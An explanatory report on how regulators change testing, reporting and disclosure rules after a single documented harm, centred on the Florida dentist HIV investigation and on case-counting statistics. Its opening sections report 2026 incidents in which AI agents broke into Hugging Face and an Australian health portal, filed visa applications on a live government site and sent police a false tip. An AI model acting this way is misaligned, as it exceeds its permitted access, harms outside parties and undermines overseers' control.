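# Changing testing, reporting and disclosure rules after one documented harm from a new technology

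## What one documented harm can show and which rules it can change

When a new technology harms someone for the first time and the case is well documented, a public authority has to decide whether to change its rules. Epidemiologists call the case that starts such an inquiry the index case, and the term also fits a crash or a computer break-in. Medicine and transport have the longest experience with this problem. When a patient falls ill after a new treatment, or a new type of aircraft crashes, an agency must work out from one event what to ask of every hospital, manufacturer or airline. Legislators and agencies have faced the same problem with artificial intelligence since July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction) and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

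### What makes a case well documented

A well-documented case has a known exposure, a known harm, a traced link between the two, and preserved evidence that outsiders can check. Many reports of harm lack at least one of these.

Exposure means contact with the suspected cause, and documenting it for a medicine takes more than the product's name. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines, and its guidance for drug companies, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, lists what a good report should contain: the dose, the lot number, the dates of treatment, and every other product the patient was taking, including those recently stopped. With the lot number, an investigator can tell whether the drug itself is dangerous or only one batch. The list of other products helps to show whether something else caused the harm.

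The harm needs an equally exact description. In its manual for committees that review suspected vaccine injuries, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2019) gives the example of "altered consciousness", which different observers use for anything from lethargy to coma. Without a valid diagnosis, a committee cannot classify the case.

People do not yet agree on what counts as an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes both events that caused real harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, and notes that no definition had won general agreement by July 2025. Guidance published by three US agencies in October 2026 uses the term "control incident". Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed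 action and so compromises its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. In Hoefer's example, a model from the AI company Anthropic could not load a practice copy of a US government form, found the real form on a live State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. An authority that accepts control incidents could probably treat this as an index case, but one that requires a known harm could not.

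The link between a medicine and an illness is usually the hardest part to trace, since many people fall ill shortly after taking a medicine that didn't cause their illness. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of case in which a single patient is enough to establish the link. A laboratory may find that a kidney stone consists of the drug itself. The pattern of injury may be so specific that only the drug could have produced it, as when a cancer drug leaks out of a vein and damages the tissue around it. A controlled test may reproduce the reaction on the patient's skin. Or the microbe that infected the patient may match the one in the product. *Transmission of HIV Infection during an Invasive Dental Procedure*, a report by the CDC, the US public health agency, relies on a comparable match between the virus of a Florida dentist and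 the viruses of three of his patients.

Investigating a single harm depends on preserving evidence such as blood samples or computer logs. WHO tells committees to wait until the investigation is complete before reaching a verdict, because a judgement based on partial information can mislead. It also tells them to store cases they cannot yet judge, so that they can reopen them if later reports come in. Under the October 2026 guidance, as Hoefer describes it, AI developers should similarly keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what the agents did.

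### What one case can prove

WHO distinguishes whether a vaccine can cause a given injury in anyone ("Can it?") from whether it caused the injury in a particular patient ("Did it?"). Usually, researchers first establish through studies of large populations that the vaccine can cause the injury, and a committee then uses that result to judge the individual case.

A single case can prove that a harm is possible, even if everybody had believed it was not, provided the evidence of causation is strong enough. For example, if a laboratory isolates the virus of a mumps vaccine from the spinal fluid of a vaccinated patient with meningitis, WHO accepts this as definitive proof that the vaccine caused that patient's illness. The case therefore also proves that the vaccine can cause meningitis.

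The FDA and WHO both warn that investigators can rarely be very certain whether a product caused the event in any one report. The FDA does accept that a single well-documented report may be a safety signal, meaning a concern about more harm than would be expected from the product's use. It considers a lone report stronger if the patient reacted again on taking the drug a second time, or if the event is very rare among people who have not taken it. A signal is a reason to investigate, and the investigation may clear the product.

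A single case cannot show how often the harm happens. A rate is the number of new cases divided by the number of people exposed, and reports give neither figure reliably. The FDA points out that some cases always go unreported and that the number of people exposed is at best an estimate. FDA staff similarly warn that users cannot calculate rates from the unverified reports in the agency's current public database.

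Suppose 10,000 people have used a new device and one injury has come to light. The injury rate is one in 10,000 if that is the only injury, but one in 500 if nineteen others went unreported. The known injury looks the same at either rate. Aronson and Hauben claim more for single cases than either agency does, but they concede that even after a definitive case, researchers need independent data to quantify the risk.

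### Testing, notification and disclosure

If the battery of a new electric scooter catches fire while charging and burns out a flat, an authority that accepts the battery as the cause might change the rules on testing, reporting or disclosure.

A testing rule requires specific checks on a product, donor, practitioner or AI model before it goes into use. Here it might require manufacturers to charge a sample of every new battery 500 times in a laboratory before selling it. A notification rule requires somebody to report an incident to a public authority. For example, a manufacturer that learns of a battery fire might have to tell the product safety office within three days. A disclosure rule requires somebody to inform the people exposed or the public. The manufacturer might have to write to every owner of the battery and warn them not to charge it overnight.

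The laboratory test might have kept this battery off the market. The report to the safety office lets officials connect this fire with the next one, though it doesn't help the people whose flat burned. The letter reaches people who already have the battery at home, whom a test on future batteries cannot protect.

Much of a notification rule's effect depends on its reporting threshold and its reporting clock. The threshold is the set of conditions an event must meet before anyone has to report it. The clock is the time allowed for the report and the moment that time starts. A deadline set three days after a fire can fall months before one set three days after the manufacturer learns of the fire.

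People in AI policy often blur these duties. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, complains that its field treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as interchangeable, and warns that mechanisms built on that confusion will serve their purposes poorly. The word "disclosure" is similarly ambiguous. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately "disclose" incidents. According to Hoefer, it then set out to design a process for flagging incidents to federal officials. This is a form of notification that might tell nothing to the people whose data or systems an agent has touched.

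### Who changes the rules

Health agencies often issue guidance. The FDA says that "should" in its guidance marks a recommendation, which a company can ignore without breaking the law unless a statute or regulation also requires it. But an agency can write guidance while much is still uncertain and revise it as more cases are reported.

A regulator with power over licences can issue an order. For instance, an aviation authority can ground every aircraft of one type until mechanics have inspected it.

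Legislatures act by statute, which takes longer and is harder to undo. One such statute is New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most powerful AI models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours or, in some cases, 24. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

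Companies can change their own policy at once, and can reverse the change just as easily. OpenAI made such a change after one of its agents breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system in June 2026. The breach did not become public until September. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised before a parliamentary committee and said the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop a model's training if the model accessed the internet improperly. He also said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting framework. On 12 October the committee wrote to the prime minister, citing the breach as evidence that Australian data needed stronger safeguards, and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies.

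On 10 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that the government would create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. The government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), these only call for officials to consider time limits for reporting, with no rule and no start date. Five months after the breach, Australia had a company's promise and a government plan, but the review had created no new duty to report.

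### Acting on a fluke and waiting too long

An authority that changes the rules after the first documented case of harm may be reacting to a coincidence, but if it waits, the same harm may reach more people.

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, went back after 18 years to the drug reactions that four leading medical journals had first reported in 1963. Of the 47 anecdotal reports, 35 were clearly correct. The 12 doubtful ones were all among the 19 reports that had lacked good support from the start, such as a repeat reaction or a basis in known pharmacology. Later work verified only seven of those 19. An authority therefore has good reason to check how well documented a case is before deciding how much to trust it.

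The other twelve were not necessarily false, and perhaps nobody had checked them. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, searched for follow-up studies on 56 suspected new drug reactions and found none that confirmed or closely examined any of them. Those suspicions came from statistical screening of large databases, not from single patients, so the comparison is loose. Still, an authority that waits for somebody else to confirm a suspected harm may be waiting for a study that nobody has started.

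Blaming a technology for a harm it didn't cause and missing a harm it did cause can both hurt people. WHO warns that if people wrongly blame a vaccine for a coincidental illness, the public may lose confidence in it and the disease may return. It cites the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism as an example of an allegation that can do damage long after researchers have disproved it. Trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, found no statistically significant serious harm, and the United States licensed it in 1998. Some vaccinated infants then developed a bowel obstruction, and at first nobody could tell whether the vaccine was responsible. Investigators found that it did increase the risk, and in October 1999 a federal advisory committee voted to stop recommending it.

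When a technology is new, people are more likely both to miss a real harm and to blame the technology for a harm it did not cause, partly because few people have used it. Suppose a harm affects one user in 10,000 and a trial enrols 3,000 people. The chance that the trial contains no case is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74 per cent, so a trial with no cases is weak evidence of safety. But a single coincidental illness among the same 3,000 people looks like a rate of one in 3,000, and may scare users away from a harmless product.

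Authorities also lack a baseline, the rate at which the same harm occurs without the technology. If an illness normally affects one person in 10,000 each month, and a million people start a new medicine, about 100 of them will fall ill within a month by chance. An authority that knows the baseline expects those 100 cases and looks for an excess. Without it, officials may blame the product for the first case or attribute a real excess to chance. Medical records can supply the baseline for familiar diseases, but AI agents have no comparable history. The October 2026 guidance created channels through which US developers can report control incidents and near misses, but its practices are voluntary.

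A drug company does not control a patient's body or a doctor's notes, but the logs of an AI model usually sit on the developer's servers. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and that the police, who heard about it in early October, criticised the delay. Outsiders who rely on the developer for evidence cannot check whether an incident has an innocent explanation, or count incidents they have not been told about. The logs may be better evidence than a patient's memory, since they can record each action in sequence, but their value depends largely on whether the developer keeps them and hands them over.

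An authority that wants to avoid both errors has to fill these gaps in a sensible order, although it may need to warn people in immediate danger before it has finished counting cases:

1. Establish that the technology caused the harm in the index case.
2. Estimate how many more cases there are, if possible with a look-back investigation, which means tracing and testing people exposed earlier to the same source.
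3. Decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and the possible harm grave enough, to act now.
4. Change the testing rule, if some feasible check would have caught the problem.
5. Write the notification rule, with its threshold and its clock.
6. Tell the people exposed, and settle what the public should know.

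## Establishing that the technology caused the harm

In 1990 the CDC investigated whether a Florida dentist with AIDS had given HIV to one of his patients. Nobody had documented HIV transmission from a health worker to a patient before. The agency published its evidence in stages between July 1990 and May 1993, by which time it had linked six patients' infections to the dentist. Congressional auditors and other scientists examined the work in detail, so its weaknesses are about as well known as its results.

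### Ruling out other exposures

Doctors diagnosed a young woman, patient A, with AIDS in December 1989. In a routine interview she denied injecting drugs, receiving a transfusion or having sex with anyone who had HIV, but said she suspected a former dentist had AIDS. According to *CDC's Investigation of HIV Transmissions by a Dentist* (1992), an audit by the US General Accounting Office, Florida's health department could find no other explanation and asked CDC for help.

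CDC published the findings on patient A in July 1990 in *Possible Transmission of Human Immunodeficiency Virus to a Patient*. The dentist had pulled two of her molars 24 months before her diagnosis and three months after his own. Health staff interviewed her, her family and her friends several times and read her medical records. Both of her boyfriends tested negative, and she had never had a job that exposed her to blood.

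The timing was less convincing. Four weeks after the extraction, she had seen a doctor about a sore throat. This might have been the short illness that often follows HIV infection, but she did not have the fever or rash that usually come with it. She had also developed AIDS unusually fast. Only about 5 per cent of people who catch HIV from a transfusion develop AIDS within two years. She had never taken an HIV test before, so nobody knew whether she already had the virus at the time of the extraction.

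Interviews of this kind depend on people telling strangers about their sex lives and drug use. Privacy rules made the answers hard to check, because investigators could ask a person whom he had had sex with but not whether he had had sex with a particular patient. The patients also had money at stake. GAO notes that three of them received settlements of $1 million from the dentist's insurer.

Even honest answers from the patients would not have proved that the dentist infected them. By July 1991, 12,329 Americans with AIDS had at first reported no known risk, and 491 were still in the category of no identified or other risk after follow-up. Of these people, CDC linked only the dentist's patients to a health worker. Treatment by an infected dentist is also weak evidence, since GAO estimated that dentists with HIV may have carried out more than four million invasive procedures in the United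 States in 1990 alone. GAO concluded that the comparison of the viruses had to be the main evidence.

### Comparing the viruses

HIV makes copying errors as it multiplies, so an infected person soon carries a population of slightly different variants. The viruses of two people are practically never identical, but they still resemble each other if one person recently infected the other. To measure the resemblance, a laboratory reads the same stretch of viral DNA from both people and calculates the percentage of positions where the letters differ, called the genetic distance. In a stretch of 240 letters, a distance of 2.5 per cent means six differences.

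Until then, scientists had measured how much viruses differed between people they already knew were linked. CDC instead inferred a link from the similarity of the viruses, but there was no accepted threshold for how similar they had to be.

CDC first compared patient A's virus with the dentist's by working out a consensus sequence for each, made up of the most common genetic letter at each position. The two sequences differed by 1.2 per cent. Seventeen other North American viruses differed from the dentist's by 8.1 per cent on average, and none by less than 5.1 per cent. But CDC had not selected any of the 17 from the area around the practice, and if a local strain was circulating, two people there might have had similar viruses without one infecting the other. The laboratory staff also knew which sample came from the dentist and which from patient A, and GAO called this the most obvious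 mistake in the genetic work. At this stage CDC claimed only that transmission was possible.

The comparison improved as more patients came forward. Shortly before he died in September 1990, the dentist wrote an open letter urging his former patients to take an HIV test. That testing identified some infected patients, others contacted CDC, and the health department found one by matching patients' names against the state's AIDS records. Meanwhile, investigators collected blood samples at two HIV clinics within 90 miles of the practice as local controls.

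The table gives the average distances for the linked patients. The January 1991 figures come from CDC's second report, the June figures from CDC's *Transmission of HIV Infection During Invasive Dental Procedures*, the 1992 figures from Ou and colleagues' *Molecular epidemiology of HIV transmission in a dental practice* (1992), and the 1993 figures from CDC's *Investigations of Persons Treated by HIV-Infected Health-Care Workers*. The laboratories did not always compare the same stretch of the gene, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

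| Published | Patients | Distance from dentist | Distance from comparison group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | A | 1.2% | 8.8% | 17 North American viruses |
| January 1991 | A, B, C | 3.4% (average among all four people) | about 13% | 7 local controls and 21 other North American viruses |
| June 1991 | E | 2.5% | 9.4% | 31 local controls |
| June 1991 | G | 4.6% | 11.2% | 31 local controls |
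| May 1992 | A, B, C, E, G | 4.0% | 11.2% | 30 local controls |
| May 1993 | I | 4.3% | 12.0% | 34 local controls |

To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the investigators ranked patients and controls by their distance from the dentist's virus. In January 1991 they had three patients and eight controls. If the order were random, the three patients would take the three closest places once in 165 tries, a probability of 0.006, which is the figure CDC published. With five patients and 30 controls, the chance falls to one in 324,632. Doubling it to allow for the opposite extreme gives about six in a million, which matches the figure from Ou and colleagues.

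Six in a million is the chance of getting that ranking if the patients' viruses were no closer to the dentist's than the controls' were, and it shouldn't be read as the chance that he was not the source. The figure shrinks whenever investigators add controls whose viruses are distant from his, even if no patient's virus is any closer.

The patients whose viruses did not match are perhaps better evidence that the method worked. Patient F had been a sexual partner of patient E and had also visited the dentist. He denied any risk when interviewed, but CDC found risk factors in his records, and his virus differed from the dentist's by 9.2 per cent. Patient D, who had known risk factors, also had an unrelated virus. If the comparison had linked every infected patient to the dentist, laboratory contamination would have been a natural suspicion. A laboratory outside CDC also verified the sequences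 from patients A and B and one control.

### Challenges to the sequencing

Smith and Waterman (1992), in *The Continuing Case of the Florida Dentist*, raised several objections to the paper by Ou and colleagues, which appeared in the same issue of *Science*. The laboratory had read five to 12 sequences from each patient but only one from most of the controls. An average over many sequences varies less than a single reading, so the ranking test compared unlike quantities. Ou and colleagues had also tried more evenly matched comparisons, which gave slightly less significant results.

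The family tree of the viruses was less certain than the genetic distances between them. Biologists test such a tree by drawing random samples from the data and rebuilding the tree from each sample. A group of viruses that belongs together should reappear nearly every time. The viruses from the dentist and the five patients formed a group in only 79 of 100 rebuilt trees.

Smith and Waterman also looked at three mothers who had passed HIV to their babies. Some sequences from a mother and her child differed as much as sequences from unrelated mothers. There was a similar overlap for patient I, the last of the Florida patients. The CDC found distances of up to 7.8 per cent between her sequences and the dentist's, while her closest match among the controls differed by 6.8 per cent. Investigators therefore cannot establish a link from a single pair of sequences and need averages over many pairs.

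In February 1993 Ronald DeBry, an evolutionary biologist at Florida State University, and his colleagues published a reanalysis with new control sequences. They could not rule out that the dentist and his patients had each picked up a similar local variant of HIV. "You really can't prove it one way or the other," DeBry said in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Raises Questions About Dentist's Role in HIV Infections* (1993). Hillis and Huelsenbeck (1994) replied to him in *Nature* with *Support for dental HIV transmission*. Wider analyses using several methods of building evolutionary trees again grouped the dentist with his patients.

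Patient I is probably the best evidence against DeBry's alternative. She was a teenager who learned she had HIV when she applied for military service in late 1992. Five of her six sexual partners tested negative, and investigators never found the sixth. All nine of her complete sequences shared 12 unusual letters at particular positions. Each of the dentist's six sequences had at least 11 of the 12, and so did all 34 from the other linked patients. CDC found no more than five of them in any sequence from the local controls or the national HIV database. If DeBry's alternative were true, six people would have had to catch the same rare variant separately and also happen to share a dentist who carried it.

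Similar viruses in two people do not show who infected whom. They also cannot rule out an unknown third person who infected both, as *Molecular source attribution* notes in discussing the Florida case. Taken alone, the published tree might suggest that the dentist caught HIV from patient C, according to *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales*. Dates are needed to establish the direction of infection. The dentist had symptoms of HIV infection by late 1986. Patient G tested negative when he gave blood that year, had two appointments with the dentist in July 1988 and tested positive in November 1990. Patient G is therefore a better case than patient A, although the investigation began with her.

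### The unknown route of transmission

CDC never established how the virus passed from the dentist to his patients. All the linked patients in the early reports denied having sex with him, and he had not put any of them under general anaesthetic. An acquaintance claimed that the dentist might have infected people on purpose to draw attention to AIDS, but GAO found no good evidence for this and much against it.

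Dirty instruments were a more serious possibility. Staff told CDC that they sometimes washed their gloves between patients instead of changing them, wiped some equipment with alcohol and reused disposable parts. Ciesielski and colleagues (1992), in *Transmission of human immunodeficiency virus in a dental practice*, found that four of the first five linked patients had visited on the same day as another linked patient, but chance could easily account for that. They found no hygiene lapse that would explain the infections, and they thought direct transmission from the dentist more likely than transmission between patients. HIV survives poorly outside the body, and the patients' viruses were somewhat closer to the dentist's than to each other's. The gap was small for patient I, whose virus differed from the dentist's by 4.3 per cent and from the other patients' by 4.9 per cent.

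The remaining possibility is contact with the dentist's blood. He remembered occasional needlesticks, and he or an assistant recapped used needles by hand. But neither he nor any patient could recall an injury that had exposed a patient to his blood, and the practice kept no injury log. Patient I had received only fillings, with no extraction or root canal.

The number of infections is also unexpectedly high. In a draft estimate, CDC multiplied a 0.4 per cent chance that a dentist injures himself during a procedure by a 32 per cent chance that the injury touches the patient's wound, and then by a 0.03 to 0.3 per cent chance of infection. The resulting risk is roughly one in 260,000 to one in 2.6 million per procedure. At that rate, five infections in one practice within two years are almost impossible. But the rates are averages, and this dentist may have injured himself more often or had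 unusually large amounts of virus in his blood.

An authority can know the source of a harm without knowing what to prohibit. GAO accepted that the dentist had infected the five patients, but warned that the case gave little guidance on prevention because it did not show that any procedure was riskier than another. CDC had already issued recommendations for infected health workers in July 1991.

### Criteria for judging a single case

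The four kinds of case that Aronson and Hauben consider decisive come with conditions. A kidney stone that contains only a little of the drug does not prove that the drug caused it, because the stone may have been there already and the drug may have settled on it. Latex in the cartridge, rather than the drug, can cause a reaction around an injection. When doctors test for a skin reaction that needs sunlight, they should also apply a patch without the drug, and one with the drug that they keep away from ultraviolet light.

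The Florida case also involved matching infections, but the match was not exact. HIV changes so quickly that the laboratory could show only that the viruses were much more alike than those of strangers. Bacteria usually change more slowly, which helps investigators match them, as they did in the stool-transplant cases.

Some critics doubt that any single case can establish a cause. A post on The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, argues that a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, and a case history contains only what did happen. This objection is fair when applied to a story about a patient who took a pill and fell ill, but weaker where investigators have controls. In Florida, the local controls showed at least roughly what patient A's virus would have looked like if she had caught it from someone else in the area.

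Most drug reactions leave no such physical trace, so assessors rely on more general questions. Did the reaction follow the drug within a plausible time? Did it stop when the patient stopped taking the drug, and return when the patient took it again? Could something else have caused it? *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes the scale of WHO's drug-monitoring centre, on which a reaction with plausible timing is "probable" if there is no other explanation and only "possible" if there is one.

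The Naranjo questionnaire assigns points to the answers to similar questions. A total of nine or more means that the drug definitely caused the reaction, five to eight means probably, and one to four means possibly. Very few reports score nine or more. In *A system for reporting and evaluating adverse drug reactions of herbal medicine*, which covers 1,028 reports from Taiwan, only 18 did. Often the information needed to answer a question doesn't exist. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients* covers 52 reactions at an Ethiopian hospital, and the assessors could not answer the question about re-exposure for 41 of them.

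The Florida patients do surprisingly badly on this questionnaire, though it takes some stretching to apply it to a virus:

- **Timing (two points).** Patient G earns both, because he tested negative before his treatment. Patient A earns none, because nobody knows when she caught the virus.
- **Withdrawal (one point) and re-exposure (two points).** Neither patient can earn these. HIV does not go away when a patient changes dentist, and nobody could ethically repeat the exposure.
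- **Alternative causes (two points).** Both patients earn these if the assessor trusts the interviews.
- **Objective evidence (one point).** Both earn this for the laboratory results.
- **Earlier conclusive reports (one point).** Neither earns this, because there were none.

The other questions, such as those on dose and placebo, add no points here. Patient G scores five, the lowest score for "probable", and patient A scores three, which is only "possible". An index case cannot earn the point for earlier reports, and a permanent infection also cannot earn the points for withdrawal and re-exposure, however good the laboratory work is. An authority that required a "definite" score could not have acted on the Florida dentist case. The questionnaire is more useful as a list of what to find out than as a score.

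It also has no question about other people with the same exposure. Finding nearly the same virus in five more patients from one practice was arguably the closest the investigators could have come to re-exposure.

### Lost records, missing samples and hidden exposures

The dentist had sold his practice in July 1989, eight months before CDC first interviewed him. By then he had thrown out the appointment books and passed most patient records on to other dentists. When two linked patients visited on the same day, nobody can tell who came first. Investigators could not find the dental records of patients E, G and I, and had to rely partly on bills and insurance claims.

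Investigators also questioned the dentist poorly. CDC interviewed him only once, briefly and without a dental expert, and wrote a one-page summary. He then referred all questions to his lawyer. Florida's confidentiality law barred CDC from contacting his staff or former patients without his consent, which he gave on 24 August 1990, ten days before his death. State officials had met him twice more to seek his consent, but according to GAO they made no real effort to question him further and took no notes.

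CDC also had no blood samples taken from the dentist between 1987 and 1989, when the infections probably took place, so it could not establish how much virus he carried then. The sample it measured in 1992 was taken in March 1990.

Investigators can easily miss an alternative exposure when someone has reasons to hide it. Patient F's records contradicted his denial, but there may have been no records to contradict someone else's. Patient C reported multiple partners, and investigators could not trace all of them.

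Investigators can also be too quick to accept another explanation for the harm. CDC normally worked down a list of known risks and stopped at the first one that applied. If a man had once had sex with another man, his infection counted as explained, and nobody would have checked whether his dentist had infected him. In the Florida practice, the laboratory also compared the viruses of patients with known risks, and could use the results to rule out the dentist as the source of their infections.

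Investigators could not always test for a link in other cases. When CDC reviewed the practices of other infected health workers, it found five patients with HIV and no identified risk. Sequencing showed no link to the health worker for three of them. Of the other two, one died before giving a blood sample and the other refused to give one.

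## Estimating how many more cases there are

CDC estimated that about 1,600 surgeons and dentists with HIV were practising in the United States in 1990. After it linked several infections to one of them, it had to find out whether the others' patients were in similar danger. Only a search for more cases can answer that kind of question, but an investigator can first calculate which rates of harm are consistent with the known case.

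### The range of rates that fits one case

Rare events that happen independently of each other follow the Poisson distribution. If a technology causes μ harms on average in a given number of uses, the chance of seeing none is e^−μ and the chance of seeing exactly one is μe^−μ. After one observed harm, the exact 95 per cent interval runs between two values of μ, which statisticians calculate from the tails of the distribution, as course notes from McGill University explain:

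- **Lower limit.** One or more harms would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. Solving 1 − e^−μ = 0.025 gives μ = 0.025.
- **Upper limit.** One harm or none would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. Solving e^−μ(1 + μ) = 0.025 gives μ = 5.57.

CDC's *Lower and upper 95 percent confidence limit factors*, a table for people working with small numbers of deaths, gives the same limits to six decimal places, 0.025318 and 5.571643. The upper limit is 220 times the lower one.

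An investigator can turn the limits into rates by dividing them by the number of people exposed. In France, 983 patients of an orthopaedic surgeon who had HIV were tested, and researchers attributed one infection to him. Dividing the limits for one case by 983 gives a risk between one in 39,000 and one in 176. *Risk of HIV transmission by healthcare workers*, a systematic review by Diel, Gottschalk and Nienhaus, gives almost the same range using a slightly different formula.

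The risk of a product with no known harm also has an upper limit. If the risk per use is p, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

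*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, for the risk, but the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 per cent of patients. The new agent could therefore cause serious reactions twelve times as often as the old one and still have caused none in these 167 patients.

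Some publications use 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Statistical software often leaves 2.5 per cent above the upper limit even when there is no lower limit, so the result is a 97.5 per cent limit, as GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* points out. With this stricter limit, the first harm raises the upper limit only from 3.7/n to 5.6/n. An authority that finds 5.6/n intolerable should probably have been worried by 3.7/n before the first harm occurred.

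The interval for one event can be too high when the event is an index case. It assumes that somebody chose a product and then counted its harms, but an authority usually notices a product because it has harmed someone. Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 products, each used 1,000 times, and each harms one user in a million. On average, one product will cause a harm. The lower limit of its interval will be about one in 39,000, which is 25 times the true rate.

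### Prior beliefs and early harms

Bayes' rule lets an authority account for what it believed before the harm. It multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

In an invented example, a new device harms either one user in 1,000,000 or one in 1,000, and officials give the higher rate a 1 per cent chance. One harm then occurs in the first 1,000 uses. The probability of exactly one harm is 36.8 per cent at the higher rate and 0.1 per cent at the lower, a likelihood ratio of about 368. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by this ratio gives new odds of 368 to 99, so the probability of the higher rate rises from 1 per cent to about 79 per cent.

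The same harm is much weaker evidence for the higher rate if it comes late. At that rate, the officials would have expected about ten harms in 10,000 uses, so a long harmless record before the first one is strong evidence for the lower rate. The table shows what they would believe if the first harm came at different points.

| First harm occurs at use number | Belief in the higher rate afterwards |
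|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 5,000 | 6% |
| 6,900 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% |

At about 6,900 uses, the harmless uses lower the officials' belief as much as the harm raises it. Because the calculation depends on the total number of uses, belief also falls if the harm comes early and thousands of harmless uses follow. An authority that acts on an early case therefore has good reason to keep counting uses afterwards.

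The result also depends heavily on the prior, so two officials who agree on every fact of the case can reasonably disagree about whether the device is dangerous. The same harm in 1,000 uses raises the probability of the higher rate to only 27 per cent if the prior is 0.1 per cent, but to 98 per cent if the prior is 10 per cent.

The result also depends on which rates the officials consider. Suppose they add a rate of one in 10,000, and start with 90 per cent on the lowest rate, 9 per cent on the middle one and 1 per cent on the highest. After the harm, the middle rate is the most likely, at 64 per cent, and the highest is at only 29 per cent. The example with two rates gave 79 per cent partly because it left out the rates in between.

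Some statisticians try to avoid this problem with a "noninformative" prior, which is meant to favour no particular value. Winkler and colleagues show that this does not work when events are very rare, because the usual noninformative priors give conflicting results. All of them also put half their weight on risks above 50 per cent, which is implausible for a contrast agent. They suggest starting from the old agent's risk of 0.15 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75 per cent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk falls to 0.022 per cent.

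If the 168th patient then had a reaction, the estimate on this prior would rise to 0.53 per cent, about 25 times its previous value. On a uniform prior, which treats every risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the estimate would only double, from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent.

A cautious assumption can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. Winkler and colleagues calculate that the chance she had it is below 2 per cent if they use the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, and about 5 per cent if they use their best estimate. An authority that deliberately assumes a high rate of coincidental illness may similarly dismiss a real harm as chance.

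### Correcting for cases nobody noticed

All these calculations assume that somebody notices every harm. If people recognise only a share d of cases, each recognised case stands for about 1/d cases. For example, US gene-therapy researchers had reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to the National Institutes of Health as the rules required, so d was about 0.056 and each reported event stood for about 18 events.

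CDC made a similar correction in January 1991, in a draft called *Estimates of the Risk of Endemic Transmission of Hepatitis B Virus*. It wanted to know how many surgeons and dentists had HIV, but it had records only of the 42 surgeons and 156 dentists who had developed AIDS. Nationally, about one million people had HIV and 122,159 AIDS cases had been reported, a ratio of roughly eight to one. CDC therefore multiplied its counts by eight and arrived at 336 surgeons and 1,248 dentists. *HIV in the Health Care Workplace* (Mike and Ostrowsky, 1991), a background paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, calls the ratio a rough approximation and notes that some AIDS reports did not include the patient's occupation.

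CDC could estimate its ratio from national figures, but nobody has looked for cases of a new kind of harm before, so d, the share of cases that are recognised, is a guess. If d could be between 1 and 50 per cent, one recognised case represents between two and 100 actual cases. Chance widens the range further. Even if d is known to be 10 per cent, the Poisson upper limit of 5.57 recognised cases corresponds to 56 actual ones.

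The correction also fails if an authority applies it only to products that have already come to its attention. Suppose 100 products each injure one person and doctors recognise one injury in ten. Ten products will then have a recognised injury. Multiplying by ten gives the right total of 100 injuries across all the products, but an official who applies the same correction to any one of those ten products will conclude that it injured ten people when it injured only one.

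d also varies from case to case. Mike and Ostrowsky explain that most knowledge of how health workers pass on hepatitis B came from clusters of patients infected by the same worker, because occasional single infections are nearly impossible to detect. CDC's *Recommendations for Preventing Transmission of Human Immunodeficiency Virus and Hepatitis B Virus* counted 20 such clusters, with more than 300 infected patients, and warned that small clusters and single infections might have gone unnoticed. The share of clusters that investigators recognise is a poor guide to how many single infections they miss.

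Publicity also changes d. After the Florida dentist's letter urged his patients to get tested, an infection among them was far more likely to be detected. Multiplying the later cases by a factor estimated for the years before the letter would count many infections twice.

### CDC's look-back results

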